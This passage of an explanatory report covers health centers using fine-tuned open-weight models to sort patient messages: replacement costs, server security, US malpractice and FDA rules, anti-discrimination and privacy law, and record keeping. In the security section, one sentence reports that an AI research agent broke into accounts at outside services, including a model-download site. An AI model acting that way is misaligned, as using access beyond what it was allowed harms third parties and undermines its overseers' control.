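Suppose a new grant condition gives the ten-clinic health center from the previous section six months to stop using a fine-tuned Qwen model that sorts patients' messages. The center has kept its training examples and 1,000 test messages labeled by nurses. The hours in this example are assumptions.

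| Step | What the center can reuse | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a new model and read its licence | The original requirements | 10 |
| Fine-tune the new model | Training examples | 20 |
| Adjust the prompt and the software that reads the answers | Most of the connection to the record system | 30 |
| Test on 1,000 messages | Messages and labels | 15 |
| Compare results by language and race | Messages and labels | 20 |
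| Run both models side by side for two weeks | None | 15 |
| Approve the change, train staff and update the notice to patients | Policy and training materials | 40 |
| Total | | 150 |

At $60 an hour, the change would cost $9,000, about 2% of an average center's yearly surplus. It would take just over a third of the hours the center needed in its first year with the old model. If the center had not kept the labels, two nurses would each have to read 1,000 messages, which would add 33 hours in total at one minute per message.

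The center can't reuse anything that depends on the old model's parameters, such as a LoRA correction or a probe like Waymark's. A probe for Qwen 2.5 7B reads lists of 3,584 numbers, while Llama 3.1 8B produces lists of 4,096. Even if the lists had the same length, the numbers would mean different things. The center also needs to set new alarm thresholds.

Repeating the fine-tuning takes little computing time, and renting a graphics card for it would probably cost less than $100. However, if the training examples include patients' messages, the center would have to send them to the company that rents out the card, which may defeat the purpose of running a local model.

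A modest loss of safety would be hard to detect. If 6% of the 1,000 test messages are urgent, the test contains 60 emergencies:

Old model, 90% sensitivity: 54 caught, 6 missed

New model, 80% sensitivity: 48 caught, 12 missed

Chance could explain six extra misses, so nurses should read every emergency that the old model caught and the new one missed. If most of them involve pregnancy, for example, the center could add a fixed rule for pregnancy danger signs before launch. The two-week trial would contain only about 28 emergencies, so it is more useful for finding software faults than for measuring sensitivity.

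The center would have to pay for all of this itself. A vendor that changed the model in its product would do most of the engineering and spread the cost over its customers, but each customer should still test the result locally. Congress helped rural carriers pay to replace their Huawei equipment, but no comparable fund appears to exist for AI models. A nonprofit like Jacaranda, which has apparently moved from Llama to Gemma, may need to ask its donors for the money.

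Cloud users also have to change models, on the supplier's schedule. MATRI and Noora Health both rely on Gemini 2.5 Flash and will have to retest their services when Google retires it. An organization using either a cloud or an open-weight model can prepare by testing a second model from another developer at its yearly review. It can reuse the same test messages and labels, so this might add a day's work and would give it a tested replacement.

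### Servers left open to the internet

An organization that runs its own model also has to protect the server. In January 2026, researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that were running Ollama and could be reached from the public internet. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models, and the Mass General Brigham researchers used it in their message study. The count covers 293 days, so not all the computers were exposed at once, and it doesn't show how many belonged to health organizations.

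Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Someone may change that setting so that colleagues can use the model from other rooms, and accidentally open it to everyone. Ollama doesn't require a password by default.

A stranger who finds such a server could use its computing power for free, slow it down until urgent messages pile up, or replace the model with an altered one. The danger is greater if the model can use tools, such as those for searching files or sending messages. Nearly half of the exposed computers had models that could use tools. If a clinic's model can search the record system, an outsider might be able to use it to read patients' records.

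The basic protections are not specific to AI. The server should be unreachable from the public internet, require a login, and have access only to the records it needs. Someone also has to install security updates and check the access logs. After an update, the center should rerun a short test, because a new version of the software may format prompts differently and change the model's answers.

The center should also check that the downloaded file matches the one the developer published. In July, CareChronicle reported that an OpenAI research agent had broken into accounts at four outside services, including Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models. Even an organization with a well-protected server depends on the security of the site it downloads from, though the report doesn't mean that anyone altered a model on Hugging Face.

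### The case for leaving security to a cloud supplier

A large cloud supplier has security staff on duty at night, can patch a fault for every customer at once, and watches for signs of misuse, such as a stolen account sending thousands of requests. A center with two IT workers can't match this. If one is on holiday and the other is ill, a serious flaw may go unpatched for a week. For many centers, a cloud service under a suitable privacy contract is probably safer than a neglected server on site.

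However, a supplier can't prevent every leak. CareChronicle also reported that search engines had indexed publicly shared Claude chats, some containing medical records and patients' names. The people who shared the chats may not have realized that strangers could find them. A clinic that uses a cloud service still has to control who has an account and what staff may share.

The supplier's patches can also create work for the clinic, which has to repeat its tests because a change that stops one kind of harmful answer may alter how the model handles other messages. A clinic should ask the supplier for a version that will not change and for written notice before the supplier withdraws it.

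Some organizations could combine the two approaches by running an open-weight model on a cloud company's managed server. The company maintains the machines and much of the software, while the organization chooses the model and decides when to change it. Patients' messages leave the building, so this doesn't suit a clinic whose main concern is privacy. It also doesn't work offline.

A center that wants to keep the model on site should first name someone to install updates and a backup for when that person is away. If it can't, it should at least keep the model on a laptop with no connection to the internet or the record system, and use the model only for drafts that staff check.

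## Liability and regulation in the United States

Suppose a federally funded health center has fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own patients' messages, and an outside firm has installed the model on a server at the center. On a Friday afternoon, a woman who is 35 weeks pregnant texts that she has a bad headache and sees spots. The model labels the message routine. A community health worker on the center's staff, who has no clinical license, trusts the label and replies with a standard text about rest and fluids. No nurse reads the message. On Sunday, untreated pre-eclampsia causes a seizure that leaves the woman with brain damage.

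No American court appears to have decided who is liable in a case like this. Lawyers would have to argue from ordinary malpractice and product liability law, which varies by state.

### What the woman would have to prove

To win a negligence claim, she would have to show that someone owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and caused her injury. The center owed her a duty because she was its patient. Whether it fell short depends on what a reasonably careful health center would have done. The model's label is not a defence in itself, because the center chose to rely on it.

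In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand described one way to think about reasonable care. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the center receives 12,000 messages a year, 6% of them urgent, and the model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%:

Urgent messages missed: 720 × 10% = 72

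Messages cleared: 72 + (11,280 × 90%) = 10,224

Cost for a nurse to read them, at one minute each and $60 an hour: about $10,200

If one in every 100 missed messages led to a $1 million injury, the expected harm would be $720,000 a year. Reading the cleared messages would be worth the cost even if the nurse caught only a few of the missed emergencies. Courts seldom calculate this precisely, but the woman's lawyer could use such figures to argue that the center should have had someone read the cleared messages.

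She would also have to show that prompt care would probably have prevented the injury. In the Magpie trial (2002), magnesium sulphate cut the risk of seizures in women with pre-eclampsia by 58%, just above the 50% she would need. The confidence interval ran from 40% to 71%, so the center's experts could argue that the true reduction was below 50%. Prompt care would also have included blood pressure treatment and perhaps an early delivery, which helps her case.

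### Five possible defendants

| Defendant | Argument against | Argument in defence |
|---|---|---|
| Health center | It let staff rely on the label and left cleared messages unread | It tested the model, and the worker broke its rules |
| Supervising clinician | The clinician approved a process that let unlicensed staff close messages alone | The clinician had no say in the process and never saw the message |
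| Community health worker | The worker ignored a danger sign | The worker followed instructions and had no clinical training |
| Installer | It installed the wrong file or broke an alert | It installed what the center ordered |
| Meta | It released a defective model | The center altered a general model and chose how to use it |

The center is the most exposed to liability. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. Since *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (Illinois, 1965), many courts have also held hospitals liable for their own failure to oversee care. Applying that rule to a clinic's choice of software requires a small inference.

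The supervising clinician would not usually be liable for every mistake by another employee, but could be liable for poor supervision. How much the worker is at fault depends on their training and instructions. A worker who ignored a written rule to call a nurse about headaches with vision changes would be more at fault than one whose manager said to trust the label.

The firm that installed the model could be liable if, for example, the center had tested the 16-bit model and the firm installed a 4-bit version without telling anyone. A limit on damages in the firm's contract would bind the center but usually not the patient.

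The same is true of the warranty disclaimer in Meta's licence, which the woman never agreed to, but she would still have a difficult case against Meta. Courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a companion chatbot's design go forward, but that was an early ruling by one trial court on a finished consumer app. Llama is more like a component, and a component supplier is usually liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building the final product.

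Meta could also argue in its defense that the center's fine-tuning caused the missed emergency, since HelpMum's fine-tuning made the same base model's vaccination answers worse. Running the woman's message through both the original and the fine-tuned model would provide some evidence. A center that builds its own tool also has no vendor to share the damages.

### When the federal government pays

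The center and its staff might not have to pay anything themselves. According to HRSA's *What is the Federal Tort Claims Act?*, health centers with federal grants can apply to have their staff treated as federal employees for malpractice purposes. The woman would then have to file a claim against the United States with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), generally within two years. If the department rejected her claim, she could sue in federal court, where a judge, without a jury, would apply the state's malpractice law.

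| Person or firm | Covered at an approved center? |
|---|---|
| Employed community health worker | Yes, in principle, even without a licence |
| Community health worker on an individual contract | Probably not, unless licensed or certified as a health care practitioner |
| Volunteer nurse | Only with separate approval |
| Firm that installed the model | No |
| Independent care-management firm | Generally no |

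The rules for employees and individual contractors come from *Policy Information Notice 99-08*, an older notice from BPHC, the HRSA bureau that runs the program. It covers all full-time and part-time employees, but only contractors who are licensed or certified practitioners.

HRSA's *Calendar Year 2027 Requirements for Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) Coverage* (2026) excludes contractors that are organizations, unless they receive part of a health center's grant and provide a full range of health services on the center's behalf. A firm that only coordinates care would not qualify, so a group like Waymark needs its own malpractice insurance. HHS has even refused coverage to doctors who contract through their own one-person corporations.

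### Does the cover reach AI-assisted care?

The regulation, in eCFR's *Covered acts and omissions*, limits coverage to injuries from "medical, surgical, dental, or related functions". It does not distinguish between care with and without software. Deciding whether a headache in late pregnancy is urgent is close to ordinary medical care, and HRSA lists triage among the activities that a center's risk-management program must address. The worker's handling of the message is therefore probably covered, although the Justice Department and federal courts decide each case separately.

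Recent cases suggest that cover may not extend to data breaches. In *Hale v. ARcare* (2026), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a health center's data security was not a "related function" because such functions must be closely connected to providing health care, according to Justia's *U.S. 8th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*. The Fourth Circuit reached a similar result in 2024. The Ninth Circuit read the phrase more broadly in *Friedenberg v. Lane County* (2023), which concerned clinic staff who failed to report that a patient had broken the terms of court-ordered treatment.

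In *Hale*, the federal government argued against covering the center. In the woman's case, the government could accept that triage is a medical function but argue that training a model and maintaining a server are not. The outcome might depend on whether her claim was about the worker's reply or the center's software.

Coverage is also less certain for people who are not patients of the center. The regulation lists some activities that qualify automatically, such as health fairs and outreach at homeless shelters, but it does not list text-message services. A center should ask HRSA for a decision before it opens its message line to the whole neighborhood. The same uncertainty applies if a center shares its model with other centers and the model harms one of their patients.

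*Appeals Courts Signal Limits of FTCA Immunity*, by Feldesman, a law firm that advises health centers, recommends separate cyber insurance and suggests discussing coverage limits of at least $1 million to $5 million with a broker. Centers can generally charge the premium to their federal grants. Organizations that rely on private insurance also have reason to check their policies for AI exclusions, because Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026.

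### The FDA's four tests

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to help diagnose or treat disease, with some exceptions. One exception covers decision-support software that passes all four tests in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance it issued on January 29:

1. The software does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.

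2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.

3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.

4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not mainly rely on the software.

The center's message sorter passes the first test because it reads text. A single blood pressure reading in a message would not change that, but a stream of readings from a monitor could. The sorter probably passes the second test too, because it analyzes the patient's description of her symptoms.

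It probably fails the third test when the user is a community health worker. The FDA defines a health care professional as someone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified "to administer health care". Some states certify community health workers, but it is unclear whether that certification counts. The guidance lists nurses, pharmacists and social workers, among others, but not community health workers. Software that gives such recommendations to patients is a device.

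Giving the tool to a nurse would not solve the problem. The FDA says software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth test, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. One of its examples is software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. Software that looks for signs of pre-eclampsia is very similar.

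The fourth test also calls for a plain description of the data and validation behind the software. A center can describe its own training examples and test results, but it may know little about the data Meta used.

These are likely results for some common uses, assuming that the software meets the other tests:

| Use | User | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Separate billing questions from appointment requests | Office staff | Not a device |
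| List overdue screenings and the guideline behind each | Nurse | Not a device |
| Warn of a drug-allergy conflict and show the source | Pharmacist | Not a device |
| Label symptoms urgent or routine | Nurse or community health worker | Device |
| Advise a patient whether to seek care | Patient | Device |

Waymark's CITE is close to the third row because it shows clinicians a quotation and source for each warning.

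The January guidance relaxed the rule on software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements. This covers, for example, software that sorts patients with chronic back pain by recommending one type of care for each, which a professional then reviews. The same software remains under FDA oversight when the back pain follows an injury, because the patient may need immediate treatment. The center's sorter would not qualify for the relaxed rule either.

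Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) points out that this kind of leniency is policy rather than law, so a later administration could withdraw it.

A center also can't easily buy an authorized alternative. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI. In March 2026 the FDA gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not authorize sale. Even if the FDA took no action against the center, it could still face a malpractice claim, and the woman's lawyer might argue that the center should have asked the FDA before using the tool.

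### When the center has altered the model

Fine-tuning may make the center the device's manufacturer. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper the FDA published on August 18, 2026 makes clear that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not just the general model inside it. By that reasoning, the center made the finished device using Meta's general model.

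The FDA does not treat licensed practitioners as manufacturers if they create or alter software solely for their own practice and do not promote it to others. This policy might help the center, but it refers to practitioners, so it is unclear whether an organization with ten clinics qualifies. Twenty centers that shared one fine-tuned model would have a weaker case. They could reduce the risk by sharing only test results.

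The discussion paper would judge risk by how strongly the software directs an action and how much harm a wrong output could cause. A model that drafts a visit summary would rank low, and one that answers patients by itself would rank much higher. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that patient-facing tools may need stronger controls because patients are less able to spot errors. The same concern applies to workers without clinical training.

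Another idea in the paper is that model developers could voluntarily file information with the FDA for device makers to use in their applications. This could help a center that knows little about its base model, but a developer that gives a model away may see little reason to file.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance, so it does not change the rules yet. The comment period closed on October 19, and formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington. For now, the January guidance is the best source for determining whether a tool is a device, but it does not settle who counts as the manufacturer of an altered open-weight model.

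### Discrimination through decision-support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. Section 1557 covers health centers and most organizations that Medicaid pays. In 2024, HHS added a rule on "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210). The term includes any tool that an organization uses to support clinical decisions, including a model that a health center adapted itself, whether or not the FDA considers the tool a device.

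The rule has three parts:

- An organization must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- It must make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, age or another protected characteristic.
- It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each such tool.

The second and third duties have applied since May 2025. It is unclear how they apply to a language model, which has no separate field for race or age but may infer both from a message. The general ban applies either way. A center that saw its model miss more emergencies among Haitian Creole speakers than among other patients and did nothing would find it hard to show that it had made reasonable efforts.

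When HHS issued the rule, it said it might consider an organization's size and resources, what the developer had disclosed, whether the organization had customized the tool, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. A small center might therefore be expected to do less than a large hospital, but it could face closer scrutiny if it fine-tuned a model.

The 2024 regulations also require a qualified human translator to review machine translation when accuracy is essential. A center that used a small model to translate emergency advice into Spanish without review would probably break that rule.

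Enforcement is less certain than the rule's text suggests. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down gender-identity provisions of the 2024 regulations, but the ruling did not concern decision-support tools. In June 2026, Yang still counted Section 1557 among the legal tools available against biased algorithms, but noted that the current administration is skeptical of claims based on unequal results without proof of intent. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give such cases low priority. HHS may revise the rule, so a center should check the current text each year.

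### HIPAA for local and hosted models

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to providers that bill insurers electronically, which includes almost every health center. It also applies to "business associates", the companies that handle patient information for those providers. A center that runs a model locally needs fewer contracts with these companies but has to do more of the security work itself.

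| Duty | Local model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Business associate agreement | Not needed with Meta, which receives no patient data, but needed with an installer who can see messages | Needed with the hosting company, even if it stores only encrypted data |
| Security risk analysis | Must cover the server, logs, backups and staff access | Must cover accounts, connections and what the host stores |
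| Data breach | The center must detect it and notify patients | The host must tell the center, which normally notifies patients |

The center must notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the center must also notify HHS within the same period.

A paid cloud service with a business associate agreement differs from a consumer chatbot. The health center that the Indian Health Service describes does not let staff enter patient information into consumer tools such as ChatGPT.

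HIPAA allows a center to use patient information for its own operations, including quality improvement, without asking each patient. Fine-tuning a model to sort the center's own messages probably fits that purpose. Sharing the trained model is riskier. A language model can memorize its training text and repeat a patient's details, so the model file itself may contain protected information.

Removing identifiers before training reduces this risk. HIPAA's simplest method requires removing 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers and most dates. The Lausanne tests showed that small models are poorly suited to removing identifiers.

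Patients can't sue under HIPAA, but they can bring claims under state law, as they did in *Hale*. In January 2025, HHS proposed stricter security rules, including near-universal encryption and multi-factor authentication. A center that adopts both now will be prepared for those requirements if the rules take effect.

### Telling patients about AI

There is no general federal rule that a clinic must tell patients it uses AI. Conteh and colleagues describe state laws on medical AI as a patchwork. These are four of the main ones:

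| State | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| California | Clinics must label clinical messages written by generative AI and tell patients how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified provider reviewed the message |
| Texas | Providers must tell patients about AI used in their care by the first day of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency |
| Utah | Members of regulated occupations must disclose generative AI when a patient interacts with it in a high-risk exchange, such as one involving medical advice |
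| Illinois | Therapists need written consent before AI assists with recorded or transcribed sessions, and AI may not conduct therapy |

In the invented case, the California law would probably not apply, because the model only classified the message and the worker sent a standard reply. If the model had drafted the reply, it would have needed a label even if an uncertified worker had approved it. The Texas law is broader and could cover a model that patients never see.

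States continue to add AI rules. *AI State Snapshot* (Galbreath and McCullough, 2026) reports that Connecticut has passed a law on AI transparency and protections for minors. Pennsylvania has opened a complaint system for AI bots that practise a profession without a licence. An executive order from December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws, but it does not cancel them by itself.

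Labeling a message as AI-written does not make dangerous advice acceptable. A patient with signs of pre-eclampsia who is told to rest is still in danger, even if the message says that AI wrote it.

### Kenya, Nigeria and India

Local law governs the services in the other three countries. Kenya's 2019 and Nigeria's 2023 Data Protection Acts treat health information as sensitive. India is phasing in its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. All three countries also regulate medical devices. They inherited English negligence law, so a patient could argue that a service owed her a duty of care even if it was free. No court in these countries appears to have ruled on harm from a maternal health chatbot.

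### Records that show reasonable care

The center can't prove that it acted carefully if it kept no evidence. These records would help most:

1. The reason for using the model, who approved it and what risks they considered. CHCANYS's *Artificial Intelligence* page offers an impact assessment form for health centers. CHCANYS's *Model Policy for the Use of AI Technology* (2026) advises each center to revise the policy so that it can comply. That is sound advice, because a lawyer could use a rule that staff never followed against the center.

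2. The exact model file, prompt, settings and alarm thresholds, with the dates of every change.

3. Test results for the original and fine-tuned models, broken down by language, with a note of what the center did about the emergencies they missed.

4. Written instructions on danger signs and on who reads cleared messages, with proof that staff received training.

5. For each message, the label, the reply, who read it and when, and what happened to the patient if the center knows.

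6. Errors, near misses and the response to each. HRSA already requires centers seeking malpractice cover to document near misses, complete a risk assessment every quarter and report to the board every year. One of the four assessments could cover the model.

7. Contracts, business associate agreements, the security risk analysis and notices to patients.

Some of these records could also be used against the center. If a test showed that the model missed one emergency in ten and nobody changed the process, the test results would be strong evidence for the woman. The center should ask a lawyer how to handle incident reviews, since federal law keeps some reports to patient safety organizations confidential.

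Keeping records long enough for a legal claim may conflict with patients' wish for short storage. The woman has about two years to file her claim, so if the center deletes its log after six months, the log could be gone before she files. The center could copy the label, reply and model version into her chart, which it has to keep for years anyway, and delete the rest of the log on schedule. Once it learns of a serious injury, it should stop deleting anything related to the case.

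If the center saved an open-weight model's file and settings, an expert could gather evidence by running the woman's message again and seeing how often the model calls it routine. A cloud model may be harder to test this way because the supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time the case reaches court.
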